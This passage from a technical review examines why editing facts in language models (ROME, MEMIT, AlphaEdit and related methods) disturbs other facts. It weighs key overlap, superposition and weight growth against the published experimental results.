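At 3.6 bits per parameter, Othello-GPT's roughly 25 million parameters could hold 90 million bits, or 4.5 bits for each of the 20 million training games. That is enough to record only the first two or three moves of each game, so the network has to learn rules. Morris and colleagues saw something similar in models trained on ordinary text, which memorised individual passages until their capacity was full and then began to learn patterns that also applied to new text.

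For large commercial models, the evidence is less direct. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 questions about facts of increasing obscurity, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variance. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. The fit is close partly because Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right.

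His results for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are relevant to the difference between stored facts and current states, because weights that are not used on most inputs still add to a model's store of facts. The total number of parameters explained 67% of the variance in these models' accuracy, compared with 41% for the number in use at any one time. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model of this type that used only 8.8% of its parameters on each token, and an ordinary model with the same total stored only 1.3 times as much.

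### Evidence for superposition in language models

Capacity measurements show how much information the weights hold, but not how the activations represent it. To study the representation, researchers mostly use dictionary learning, with the same kind of sparse autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues trained on game models. The best-known example is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024. It extracted millions of features, many with an obvious meaning. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats this as direct evidence of superposition, because the model's residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, and concludes that the features must be nearly perpendicular.

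The second conclusion doesn't follow, since a million directions in a few thousand dimensions must overlap but can also bunch into tight groups. The count is also weak evidence, because researchers choose how many entries a dictionary has before they train it, and any dictionary with more entries than dimensions contains overlapping directions, whatever the network does. The count would be evidence only if the entries matched features that the network really has.

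Dictionary entries often don't match a model's features one to one. A dictionary can split a feature, so a single feature for French text might become separate entries for French news and French recipes, which inflates the count. Dictionaries can also miss features. The chess autoencoders, for example, lacked accurate entries for many square states that linear probes could read. There is no complete list of a language model's true features against which to check a dictionary for such gaps.

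Tests with random networks raise a more basic doubt. A common way to score a dictionary is to have a language model describe each entry in words, then measure how well the description predicts when the entry is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied this score to dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights, and the results were similar to those for trained transformers. This is probably because text is already sparse, in that any particular word is absent from most passages. Even a random network turns each word into a recognisable vector, so a dictionary can recover words and phrases without finding anything the network has learned.

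*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found that, on an intact language model, autoencoders with parts frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on all four kinds of test. Good scores therefore don't show that the network itself uses the directions in a dictionary.

None of this disproves superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that many dictionary features have a clearer meaning than individual neurons, and that changing some of them alters a model's behaviour. Changing a random direction is unlikely to do so predictably. These experiments are evidence for particular features, but not for the total number of features. The review concludes that in large language models superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

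Hu and colleagues measured the overlap between the feed-forward keys of different facts in six families of language models and found some overlap in every layer they examined. Most overlaps were close to zero, but a minority were much larger. This pattern appeared only after whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between the entries of the keys. Whitening a set of unrelated keys by their own correlations makes them exactly perpendicular if there are no more keys than dimensions, so the remaining overlap indicates that keys outnumber dimensions. But editors usually estimate the correlations from ordinary text, where every token produces a key. The keys from that text would outnumber dimensions even in a model that knew very few facts.

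In a more convincing test, researchers would name more features than a layer has dimensions, read all of them with a single decoder and show that the network uses them. Shi and colleagues suggest a suitable measure, the number of features per dimension that one decoder can recover together. A value above 1 would still need careful interpretation, because the chess probes score above 1 even though the squares may not interfere with one another at all.

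### Millions of facts in shared weights

The claim that language models hold "millions of facts in superposition" combines a well-supported statement about weights with a much less certain one about activations. Allen-Zhu and Li trained one model, with 20 layers and a width of 1,024, on 10 million biographies. The biographies contain about 500 million bits, roughly what the model's 250 to 300 million parameters can hold at 2 bits each. If the model has the usual four hidden neurons per dimension in each layer, it has about 82,000 neurons, or one for every 120 people. Models of this size can therefore store tens of millions of facts, which must share neurons and weights.

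In this sense the facts are superposed, like the three landmarks in the small example. But the stream need not contain millions of feature directions, because many facts have the same value, different layers may store different facts, and only a few facts are active on any input. The earlier figure of 244 features per dimension for a language model is based on an assumed count of a million features, and capacity measurements can't confirm or refute it.

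The number of facts a model stores also doesn't determine how much any two of them interfere. In a model that stores millions of facts, the keys for two unrelated people may barely overlap. Two facts about Danielle Darrieux, however, can depend on nearly the same key even if the model stores almost no other facts.

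## Why changing one fact disturbs others

If two subjects have overlapping keys, editing a fact about one also changes what the layer returns for the other. The size of this spillover depends on how much the keys overlap and how much the editor changes the value. Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse of models after many edits to the overlap, while more recent studies point to the size of the changes and how they accumulate.

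### The edit as a least-squares problem

ROME looks for a new version of a feed-forward layer's second matrix, one that returns exactly the new value for the edited subject and changes the existing associations as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵkᵢ = vᵢ

- W is the matrix before the edit and Ŵ the matrix after it.
- K holds the keys of the existing associations, one per column, and V holds their values in the same order.
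- kᵢ is the key of the subject to edit, and vᵢ is its new value.
- ‖…‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries, so here it measures the total error on the existing associations.

Meng and colleagues find the key by running short random texts that end in the subject's name through the model and averaging the hidden vectors at the name's last token. When searching for the new value, they penalize outputs that change how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower after the edit places it in Rome.

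The problem then has an exact solution, provided that W already had the smallest possible error on the existing associations:

Ŵ = W + δᵢ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

Here δᵢ = vᵢ − Wkᵢ is the change the editor wants in the value, and C = KKᵀ measures how the entries of the keys vary together. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row. Multiplying the new matrix by kᵢ gives vᵢ, because the row times kᵢ equals the denominator and cancels it. The edit adds a column times a row, which is a matrix of rank one and gives ROME its name.

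Nobody has a list of the keys that a model's stored facts use, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 hidden vectors for all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia text. The edit therefore protects the layer's typical behaviour on text but gives no special protection to the facts most similar to the edited one.

MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), extends this to many facts at once. It drops the requirement that every new value be exact and adds the errors on the new facts to the quantity it minimises. It also divides the change among several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as versions of one trade-off between preserving old associations and memorising new ones. The main difference is that ROME requires the new value to be exact.

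### Spillover and whitened overlap

To find out what an edit does to another subject, multiply the added matrix by that subject's key kⱼ. The output for kⱼ changes by

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

The coefficient p, called the whitened overlap, is the inner product of the two whitened keys divided by the squared length of the whitened edited key. When p is 1, the other subject receives the whole change. When p is 0, it receives none, and when p is negative, its output moves in the opposite direction.

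Hu and colleagues apply the formula repeatedly. After n edits, the output for a subject that nobody has edited has moved by

p(k₁, kⱼ)δ₁ + p(k₂, kⱼ)δ₂ + … + p(kₙ, kⱼ)δₙ

Only later edits interfere with an earlier one, so the oldest edits accumulate the most interference. If every overlap is zero, any number of edits leaves the other associations unchanged.

A layer with two-dimensional keys shows where the overlap comes from. Suppose it stores three associations with the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. Then

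C = [1.5, 0.5; 0.5, 1.5] and C⁻¹ = [0.75, −0.25; −0.25, 0.75]

with a semicolon between the rows. For an edit at the first key, C⁻¹k₁ is (0.75, −0.25). Its inner products with the three keys are 0.75, −0.25 and 0.354, and dividing by the first of these gives 1, −1/3 and 0.47. The same calculation for the other keys completes the table:

| Edited key | Change at the first | Change at the second | Change at the third |
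|---|---|---|---|
| First | δ | −0.33δ | 0.47δ |
| Second | −0.33δ | δ | 0.47δ |
| Third | 0.71δ | 0.71δ | δ |

The second key is perpendicular to the first, yet its output moves by a third of the edit. The simplest edit, which adds δ times the first key, would leave the second key's output unchanged but move the third's by 0.71δ. The least-squares solution moves the second key's output in order to move the third's less, which lowers the sum of the squared side effects from 0.5δ² to 0.33δ². Without the third association, C is the identity matrix and the spillover is zero.

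How much an edit disturbs other facts also depends on which key the editor changes. An edit at the third key moves the first by 0.71δ, while an edit at the first moves the third by only 0.47δ. The third key lies between the other two, so it is harder to change on its own.

For N keys with h entries each, the denominators kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ add up to h, provided the keys span all h dimensions. The squared overlaps of an edited key with all keys, including itself, add up to 1 divided by its denominator. Averaged over the edited keys, the total squared spillover onto other keys is therefore at least N/h − 1. The same minimum holds for feature directions in the residual stream, with the number of hidden neurons in place of the width. Crowding therefore forces some spillover, but the minimum applies only to the total and does not determine which keys are affected.

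### Names with the same ending

The overlaps that Hu and colleagues measured, mostly near zero but with a heavy tail of larger ones, came from 128 CounterFact facts that all eleven of their models completed correctly. They also listed the pairs with the largest overlaps in the first layer of four of the models:

| Edited subject and other subject | GPT-2 Small | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98 | 1.00 |
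| Patrick Rambaud, Pierre Trabaud | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1, Windows 8.1 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov, Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The poet Mayakovsky and the Soviet dissident Bukovsky were both native speakers of Russian. According to Hu and colleagues, an edit in this layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. They take this as a sign that models represent closely related knowledge in similar ways, though they find it surprising that the representations of two operating systems from rival companies also coincide.

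Spelling explains all four pairs better. Hu and colleagues take each key at the last token of the name, and both names in each pair end in the same letters or digits. If the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, gives them the same last token, little else distinguishes their keys in the first layer. In GPT-J nothing else does, because the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer work in parallel on the same input. The first feed-forward layer therefore receives only the embedding of the current token, so two names with the same last token must have identical keys there, whatever they refer to.

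This also fits the other numbers. In GPT-J, seven pairs have an overlap of exactly 1.00, and the next largest value is 0.13, for Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000. Those two names end in the same digits, but this type of tokeniser usually has separate tokens for "2000" with and without a preceding space. In GPT-2, attention comes before the feed-forward part, so the key can contain some information about the rest of the name, and the overlaps of the four pairs stay below 1.

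The keys for Mayakovsky and Bukovsky overlap in this layer because the information that distinguishes the two men has not yet reached the place where the key forms. A model of unlimited width would show the same overlap, so crowding is not the cause. The overlap also doesn't show that the model treats similar people alike, because an American with the same surname ending would have the same key.

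Editors usually avoid this layer. Meng and colleagues edit layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, where attention has already had many layers to combine the parts of the name. When they tried ROME at different layers and tokens, edits at the last token of the subject worked best in the middle layers, both for rewordings and for neighbouring subjects. Earlier and later tokens gave poor results on one or both. Editing at an unsuitable layer or token can therefore cause spillover, however few facts the model stores. For a similar reason, WilKE, an earlier method by Hu and colleagues, chooses the layer separately for each edit.

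Even in the middle layers, the last token of a name can be the wrong place to edit. When Meng and colleagues garbled a name and restored parts of the computation, GPT-2 XL recalled the maker of Windows Media Player mainly at the token "Windows", and "Electric" contributed little to recalling where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters. An edit at "Electric" may use a key that partly matches the keys of other companies whose names end in that word. *SUIT* (2025) reports that editing methods generally disturb the residual stream most at the last token of a name, such as "ner" in "Donner", even for unedited facts.

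### Related facts and chance overlaps

If crowding were the only cause of overlap, keys would overlap about as much as random directions do. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries, so after whitening, two unrelated keys should overlap by about 1/√16,384, or 0.008. Among the 8,128 possible pairs of 128 facts, the largest chance overlap would be about 0.03. Even among a million facts unrelated to the edited one, the largest overlap with its key would be only about 0.04. Keys for names may occupy only part of the space, but if they effectively used just 1,000 dimensions, that largest overlap would still be about 0.16.

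Chance overlaps are as often negative as positive, so their effects partly cancel. Together, n unrelated edits of equal size δ typically shift an output by √n/128 times δ. If two subjects have an overlap of 0.95, editing one therefore shifts the output for the other about as much as 15,000 unrelated edits would. With an overlap of 0.13, one edit still has the effect of nearly 300 unrelated ones. The worst damage from any one edit should therefore be to related facts, or to facts whose keys resemble the edited fact's key for some other reason.

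The heavy tail in the measurements supports this. Random directions would give an approximately normal distribution with almost no values beyond 0.04, so a pair at 0.5 or above must have a more specific cause. Hu and colleagues use the whole distribution to measure superposition, including when they compare model sizes, but crowding alone explains only the narrow peak around zero.

The clearest examples of related facts are those about the same subject. ROME and MEMIT take the key from the subject's name and ignore the relation, so a person's birthplace and employer have almost the same key. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports that when MEMIT edits two facts about the same subject in GPT-J, their keys have a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeds much less often than when the second edit concerns a different subject. Adding dimensions would not solve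 this, because both keys would still come from the same name.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured the damage close to an edit on a larger scale. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J on RippleEdits and tested facts that the model had known before the edit and that should not have changed. On average, the edited models got 64.7% of these facts wrong, and ROME and MEMIT each had an error rate of 65.9%. The damage was greater when the keys of these facts lay close to the edited key, and it rose most clearly where the facts to be preserved were densely packed. Huang and colleagues stress that these are correlations, because they grouped naturally occurring facts and didn't manipulate the distances between keys.

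ROME's neighbourhood score on the same model is 78.9%, only about four points lower than before the edit, but it comes from a narrower test than these numbers do. The neighbourhood prompts concern only other subjects, and the score compares just two answers. RippleEdits includes other facts about the edited subject, where the key is nearly the same, and Huang and colleagues count any correct answer that becomes wrong.

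The keys of related subjects can overlap for two reasons, which these experiments don't separate. The layer may lack the capacity to give each subject its own key, or training may have favoured similar keys because they are useful. A model trained on little text about Bukovsky can still predict his native language from his name, and a key similar to those of other Russians lets it reuse one stored association. Limited capacity encourages this sharing but isn't necessary for it. Comparing keys in the edited layers for people who share a language but not a surname ending, across models that differ only in the number of hidden neurons, could help separate the two causes. If the keys still overlap when the layer has ample capacity, the overlap is part of how the model generalises.

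### Failure after many edits

Hu and colleagues argue that interference from overlapping keys accumulates linearly, without limit, until the model fails. To illustrate this, they edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and tracked its confidence in unrelated facts, which fell until the model no longer gave the right answers. The damage did accumulate, but they didn't vary the overlap between the edited and unedited facts or compare the damage with the sum their formula predicts, so the experiment doesn't show that overlap is the main cause.

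The total shift at an unrelated key after n edits grows linearly only if the overlaps have the same sign and the changes point in similar directions. If the overlaps are due to chance, it grows in proportion to √n. In GPT-J, the shift would then be about 8% of a typical edit after 100 edits, 25% after 1,000 and 78% after 10,000. That could explain a slow decline over thousands of edits, but it is unlikely to explain why a model becomes unusable after dozens, unless the individual changes are very large.

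Some failures are too abrupt to be explained by gradual accumulation. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) distinguishes a steady loss of facts from single edits that disable the whole model, and finds MEMIT more robust to the latter than ROME. MEMIT also forgot just over a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did. But its neighbourhood score also declined steadily as GPT-J received up to 2,000 edits one at a time.

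A better test of the overlap explanation is to insert the same facts into the same model in different ways, as the MEMIT experiments of 2022 did. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 zsRE facts in a single batch, GPT-J correctly answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 26.6% of the unrelated ones, compared with 27.0% of the unrelated ones before editing. After ROME was applied 10,000 times, the figures were 21.0% and 0.9%. Fine-tuning on all the facts together also did better than repeated ROME, with 69.6% and 24.1%. Meng and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning optimises its objective only once.

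ROME and MEMIT differ in several ways, but *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares sequential and batch edits using MEMIT alone. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT failed after about 2,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time, but still worked when 10,000 were made in a single batch. Both procedures start with the same model, facts and overlaps between keys, so crowding cannot explain why only one fails.

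The order of the calculations explains this. Basic sequential MEMIT computes each update without protecting earlier edits. A more careful version adds the keys of earlier edits to the associations it is meant to preserve, which helps considerably but doesn't undo errors that have already accumulated. Liu and colleagues derive an update that, after every step, produces the same matrix as a single batch edit. It computes all keys and targets from the original model, and before adding a new fact, it subtracts any change earlier edits have made to the output for that fact's key. The equivalence is exact only for one layer, or for several layers edited independently.

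The keys still overlap, but this correction accounts for the overlap and so removes the interference that Hu and colleagues describe. The model keeps working, so their formula does identify something that matters. On Qwen3-8B, the edits' success rate was 91.3% after 10,000 steps, down from 98.8% after 1,000. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%.

Liu and colleagues also prove upper limits on the norm of the edited matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). As edits accumulate, the limit rises linearly for basic sequential editing, rises logarithmically for the version that protects earlier edits, and stays constant for their own method. These limits assume that the change from each edit stays bounded. Near a collapse, the changes grow along with the weights, and the norm can explode. This happened in one of their runs at around 6,000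 edits, when general language ability also dropped sharply.

### Large changes and growing weights

Since spillover is the overlap multiplied by the change in value, an editing method that makes unnecessarily large changes causes more damage for the same overlap. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that editing methods routinely do this. Unedited Llama-3-8B gives the right answer to CounterFact questions an average probability of 0.49. After an edit, the new answer has a probability of 0.77 with MEMIT and 0.99 with EMMET, a version of ROME that makes edits in batches. Gupta and colleagues call this overfitting, and stop searching for the new value once the desired answer is the most likely one in every context used in the search.

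Gupta and colleagues also found that MEMIT increased the norm of the edited matrices more than tenfold over 10,000 edits, while the other matrices stayed the same. The five edited layers then contributed 85% of the total length of the vectors that all layers add to the residual stream. One edited layer's share rose from 1% to almost 40%. The model produces the edited facts partly because the outputs of these layers outweigh those of the rest of the network, which the model needs for other tasks. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues add a penalty on the distance between the edited matrix and the original.

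The table shows Llama-3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Fluency is the measure that falls when a model repeats itself.

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Neighbourhood score (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 51.3 | 373 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 50.3 | 561 |
| With the norm penalty | 85.7 | 58.5 | 367 |
| With both | 88.8 | 60.1 | 524 |

Both percentages come from comparing two possible answers, so a model that has lost all relevant knowledge would score about 50%, as plain MEMIT eventually does. Early stopping restores most of the fluency but only some of the edits, while the norm penalty restores most of the edits but leaves the text repetitive.

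High probabilities alone don't ruin a model. EMMET overfits more than MEMIT by this measure, yet its efficacy was 85.0% after the same 10,000 edits. Stopping early raised efficacy to 93.0% but did not noticeably improve performance on general tasks.

Growth in the norm is harder to interpret. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) finds it with every editing method tested and with fine-tuning restricted to a few layers. Some growth is expected, because adding many unrelated changes to a matrix almost always makes it larger. The penalty experiment is stronger evidence, since limiting the growth improved the results. But the penalty also adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix that whitens the keys, so it changes both the norm and the whitened overlaps.

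Overlap can cause the weights to grow. Suppose two keys of length 1 have an inner product of 0.95, and they are the only ones to protect in a two-dimensional layer. The least-squares edit can change one and leave the other unchanged, so their whitened overlap is zero. But separating such similar inputs takes a weight change 3.2 times as large as the simplest edit. At an inner product of 0.99, the factor is 7.1. Inputs that differ slightly from both keys can then change much more than the editor intended. Growing weights and overlapping keys are therefore partly the same problem. Other proposed causes may be connected too, such as the damage to the geometry of representations described in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024).

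Better calculations prevent the collapse without giving the model any more room, so superposition is not the fundamental cause in the sense that Hu and colleagues claim. But the edits still disturb nearby facts. With both remedies, the neighbourhood score on Llama-3-8B is 60.1%, not far above chance. On Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues report that only 11.3% of CounterFact's unrelated prompts kept their original output after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000, even though general ability barely changed. These low scores may partly reflect a strict measure, and the paper's table has no value for the unedited model. Still, the results suggest that keeping a model usable through thousands of edits is much easier than keeping neighbouring facts unchanged.

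## Edits designed to avoid overlap

If edits damage other facts because keys overlap, an edit that avoids the directions those facts use should do less damage. Some methods restrict the weight change to unused directions. Others switch off individual features identified with a dictionary, or keep new facts out of the shared weights. Results from these methods can be used to test the overlap explanation only if the methods reduce overlap, and the best-known one reduces it very little.

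### Editing along unused directions

A change to a feed-forward matrix does not affect the output for a key that is perpendicular to every row of the change. Suppose a layer has three-dimensional keys, and its outputs for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) must stay the same. An editor wants to move the output for a third subject, whose key is (0.6, 0, 0.8), by δ. The simplest edit adds the outer product of δ and this key to the matrix, but this also moves the output for (1, 0, 0) by 0.6δ. Using (0, 0, 1.25) in place of the key still moves the third subject's output by δ and leaves the other two outputs unchanged.

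This works because the third direction is free. The free directions form the null space of the preserved keys. But the weight change has to be larger, here by a factor of 1.25. If the third subject's key were (0.995, 0, 0.1), almost all of it would lie along a protected direction, and the factor would be 10.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, build this restriction into MEMIT. They multiply the weight change Δ by a matrix P that removes every component outside the null space, and then minimise

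‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and new values of the current batch, and Kₚ holds the keys of all earlier edits. The first term makes the new edits succeed, the second keeps the weight change small, and the third discourages changes to earlier edits. The objective has no term for the model's original knowledge, because P is supposed to protect it completely.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9% and a neighbourhood score of 67.9%, compared with 65.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. The unedited model's neighbourhood score was 89.5%, so the AlphaEdit edits still affected neighbouring facts. On six tests of general ability, the edited model did about as well after 3,000 edits as before.

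### How the free directions run out

Each preserved key that isn't a weighted sum of the others takes up one direction. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries, so 16,384 independent keys leave no direction free. Fang and colleagues estimate the preserved knowledge from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than that. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that the preserved keys typically use every direction at least slightly, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector and would allow no edit.

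AlphaEdit gets around this with an approximation. It treats a direction as free if the preserved keys use it very little, which it measures by the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ, where K₀ holds the preserved keys. Adding δuᵀ to the matrix, where u is a direction of length 1 with eigenvalue λ, changes the preserved outputs by a total squared error of

‖δuᵀK₀‖² = λ‖δ‖²

AlphaEdit treats every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as free to edit. A single edit along such a direction does little harm, but the errors add up. If n edits push the same outputs the same way, the squared error grows with n². Liu and colleagues measured these errors over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and found that AlphaEdit often changed the preserved outputs more than MEMIT did.

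An editor must also protect the facts it has already edited, which use up more directions as they accumulate. AlphaEdit computes P once and protects earlier edits only by penalising changes to them. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead removes from P the directions used by each new batch of keys, so the free space shrinks with every batch unless the new keys add almost nothing to the directions already taken.

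With independent keys, 10,000 edits would use up 10,000 of GPT-J's 16,384 directions. A random key would still have about 62% of its length in the remaining directions, so editing it would take a weight change only 1.6 times the usual size. After 16,000 edits, the factor would be 6.5. This suggests there is room for thousands of unrelated facts. But a subject whose key closely resembles a protected one runs short of free directions much sooner, as the key (0.995, 0, 0.1) did with only two protected directions. Lyu and colleagues report better stability and retention than earlier methods at up to 10,000 edits.

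Other methods look for a larger free space. *LOKI* (2026) uses the null space of the layer's own weight matrix, which requires no stored keys. GPT-J's matrix turns 16,384 numbers into 4,096, so its null space has at least 12,288 dimensions. But *LOKI* proves only that this space contains the directions no key uses. It can also contain directions that preserved keys do use, and an edit along those would change the keys' outputs.

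*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) protects the model's predictions rather than the layer's outputs. It estimates how sharply the error on a set of reference tasks rises as the weights move in each direction, and edits only along directions where the error barely rises. The layer's outputs can therefore change as long as the change has little effect on later layers. This leaves at least as much room for edits as an exact null space. The paper reports an average loss of general ability below 1%, but that average provides little evidence about the effect on neighbouring facts.

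### What the projection contributes

AlphaEdit's projection may contribute little to its good scores, which would make them weaker evidence that overlap causes the damage. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested the projection on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above AlphaEdit's cutoff, so the projection removed almost nothing. Switching it off left all three editing scores nearly the same for most strengths of the penalty on the size of the weight change. Changing that penalty had a large effect, and editing collapsed when it was too weak.

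Ikram and colleagues make the opposite criticism of AlphaEdit, that its null space is too restrictive. Their proof concerns exact null spaces, but the version used in practice has a cutoff that allows edits in nearly every direction, so both criticisms can be correct.

Yang and colleagues also lowered the cutoff so that the projection removed more directions. The neighbourhood score improved, but efficacy and the paraphrase score fell sharply. This is better evidence for the overlap explanation than AlphaEdit's headline results, because removing the shared directions protects other facts but also removes some directions the edit needs to work.

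Their own method has no projection. It penalises a change to each weight according to how strongly that weight affects the model's predictions, which they estimate from 1,000 general-knowledge questions. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the results were:

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase score (%) | Neighbourhood score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
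| Same penalty on every weight, no projection | 99.9 | 91.0 | 72.2 |
| FisherEdit | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |

A plain size penalty, combined with protection for earlier edits, does almost as well as AlphaEdit. This fits Gupta and colleagues' earlier finding that limiting weight growth prevents much of the damage.

All these methods have trouble preserving other facts about the edited subject. On RippleEdits, which includes such facts, Yang and colleagues report specificity (the share of unrelated answers an edit preserves) of 33.4% for AlphaEdit and 42.3% for FisherEdit on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. On CounterFact, the same model scored about 73% with either method. The two datasets differ in other ways, but a lower score is to be expected when the edited fact and the preserved one have nearly the same key, because no projection can then block one without blocking the other.

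### Up to 10,000 edits

To limit the leakage in AlphaEdit, Liu and colleagues restore a penalty on changes to the preserved knowledge. They also recompute P every 1,000 edits so that it covers earlier edits too. They compared their method with others on CounterFact, making one edit at a time. All three methods in the table protect earlier edits in some way. Efficacy is how often the new answer is the model's top choice among all possible answers, and the neighbourhood score is how often the right answer is the top choice for neighbours. By this strict measure, unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores only about 22% on neighbours.

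| Method and measure | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, efficacy (%) | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 |
| MEMIT, neighbourhood (%) | 21.5 | 14.4 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, efficacy (%) | 97.3 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, neighbourhood (%) | 19.4 | 0 | 0 |
| BetaEdit, efficacy (%) | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |
| BetaEdit, neighbourhood (%) | 19.0 | 15.1 | 10.2 |

BetaEdit is the only one of the three that still works after 10,000 edits, and without either of its additions it fails by 5,000. Its MMLU score fell only slightly, from 60.1% after 300 edits to 57.4% after 10,000, but its neighbourhood score fell by nearly half over the same period. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit lasted much longer. Its efficacy was 82.6% after 10,000 edits, compared with 27.2% for MEMIT.

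Another experiment with BetaEdit comes closer to varying overlap alone. Liu and colleagues took the key from the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the subject's name, as is usual. The prompt often ends in a common word such as "is", shared by many prompts, so the keys of different edits overlap much more. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, efficacy after 300 edits was 54.7%, compared with 96.8% with the usual key. After 2,000 edits it was zero, compared with 95.6%, and the model's general ability had collapsed. The number of facts and the width of the layer were the same in both cases, so overlap can ruin a model without any change in crowding. Some of the early failures may come from editing at a token where the model doesn't normally recall facts, but that is less likely to explain the later collapse.

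Suresh and Hariharan (2026) tested AlphaEdit independently in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. With 2,000 edits, they obtained almost the same efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores as Fang and colleagues on all three of the original models. But the edited models wrote incoherent text, even after Suresh and Hariharan replaced a faulty text-generation routine. They could not determine whether the editing or the remaining code caused the incoherence.

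When the experiment continued to 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its reading-comprehension score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also became worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound sensitive.

Their CounterFact results are harder to interpret. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 50% on all four models they tested, no better than chance. After 10,000 edits, it was 69.4% on Llama-3-8B and 97.8% on GPT-J. At least for GPT-J, a fault in the 5,000-edit evaluation seems more likely than Suresh and Hariharan's suggestion that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits. A full null space would not empty again as the edits continued, and Liu and colleagues report an efficacy of 95.9% for AlphaEdit on GPT-J after 5,000 edits, by a stricter measure. For Llama-3-8B, both teams found that AlphaEdit had failed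 by 5,000 edits.

AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models for reasons that probably have little to do with overlap. Gemma-2-2B rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream, which AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't allow for. On Phi-3, the unedited model already gave nearly the same probability to right and wrong answers in the test, so the low score after editing means little. On Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaEdit reached 99.8% efficacy, and the neighbourhood score fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%.

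### Removing features with a dictionary

An editor can also avoid overlap by working with features instead of keys. If a sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into features with clear meanings, an editor can switch off only those that carry the unwanted information. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method named SHIFT, which works in four steps:

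1. Train a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses', using only male professors and female nurses.
2. Find the dictionary features that most affect the classifier's answers.
3. Have a person inspect these features and mark the ones that concern gender.
4. Set the marked features to zero whenever the model runs.

In the training data, gender predicts profession perfectly, so the classifier learns to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues tested the classifier on biographies of men and women in both professions and reported its accuracy on the group where it did worst. SHIFT raised this worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0% with Pythia-70M, and from 18.2% to 50.0% with Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model. Removing randomly chosen features did not help, so the gain depends on which features the editor removes.

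The classifier no longer gets most of the worst group wrong, but its accuracy of 50.0% is still no better than chance between two professions. SHIFT also has an easier task than a fact editor, because it removes a broad property from the activations and doesn't need to insert anything new. Like a board edit, it leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether the edit disturbed anything else in the model. Changing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue would require features specific to her, and SHIFT doesn't test whether a dictionary contains any.

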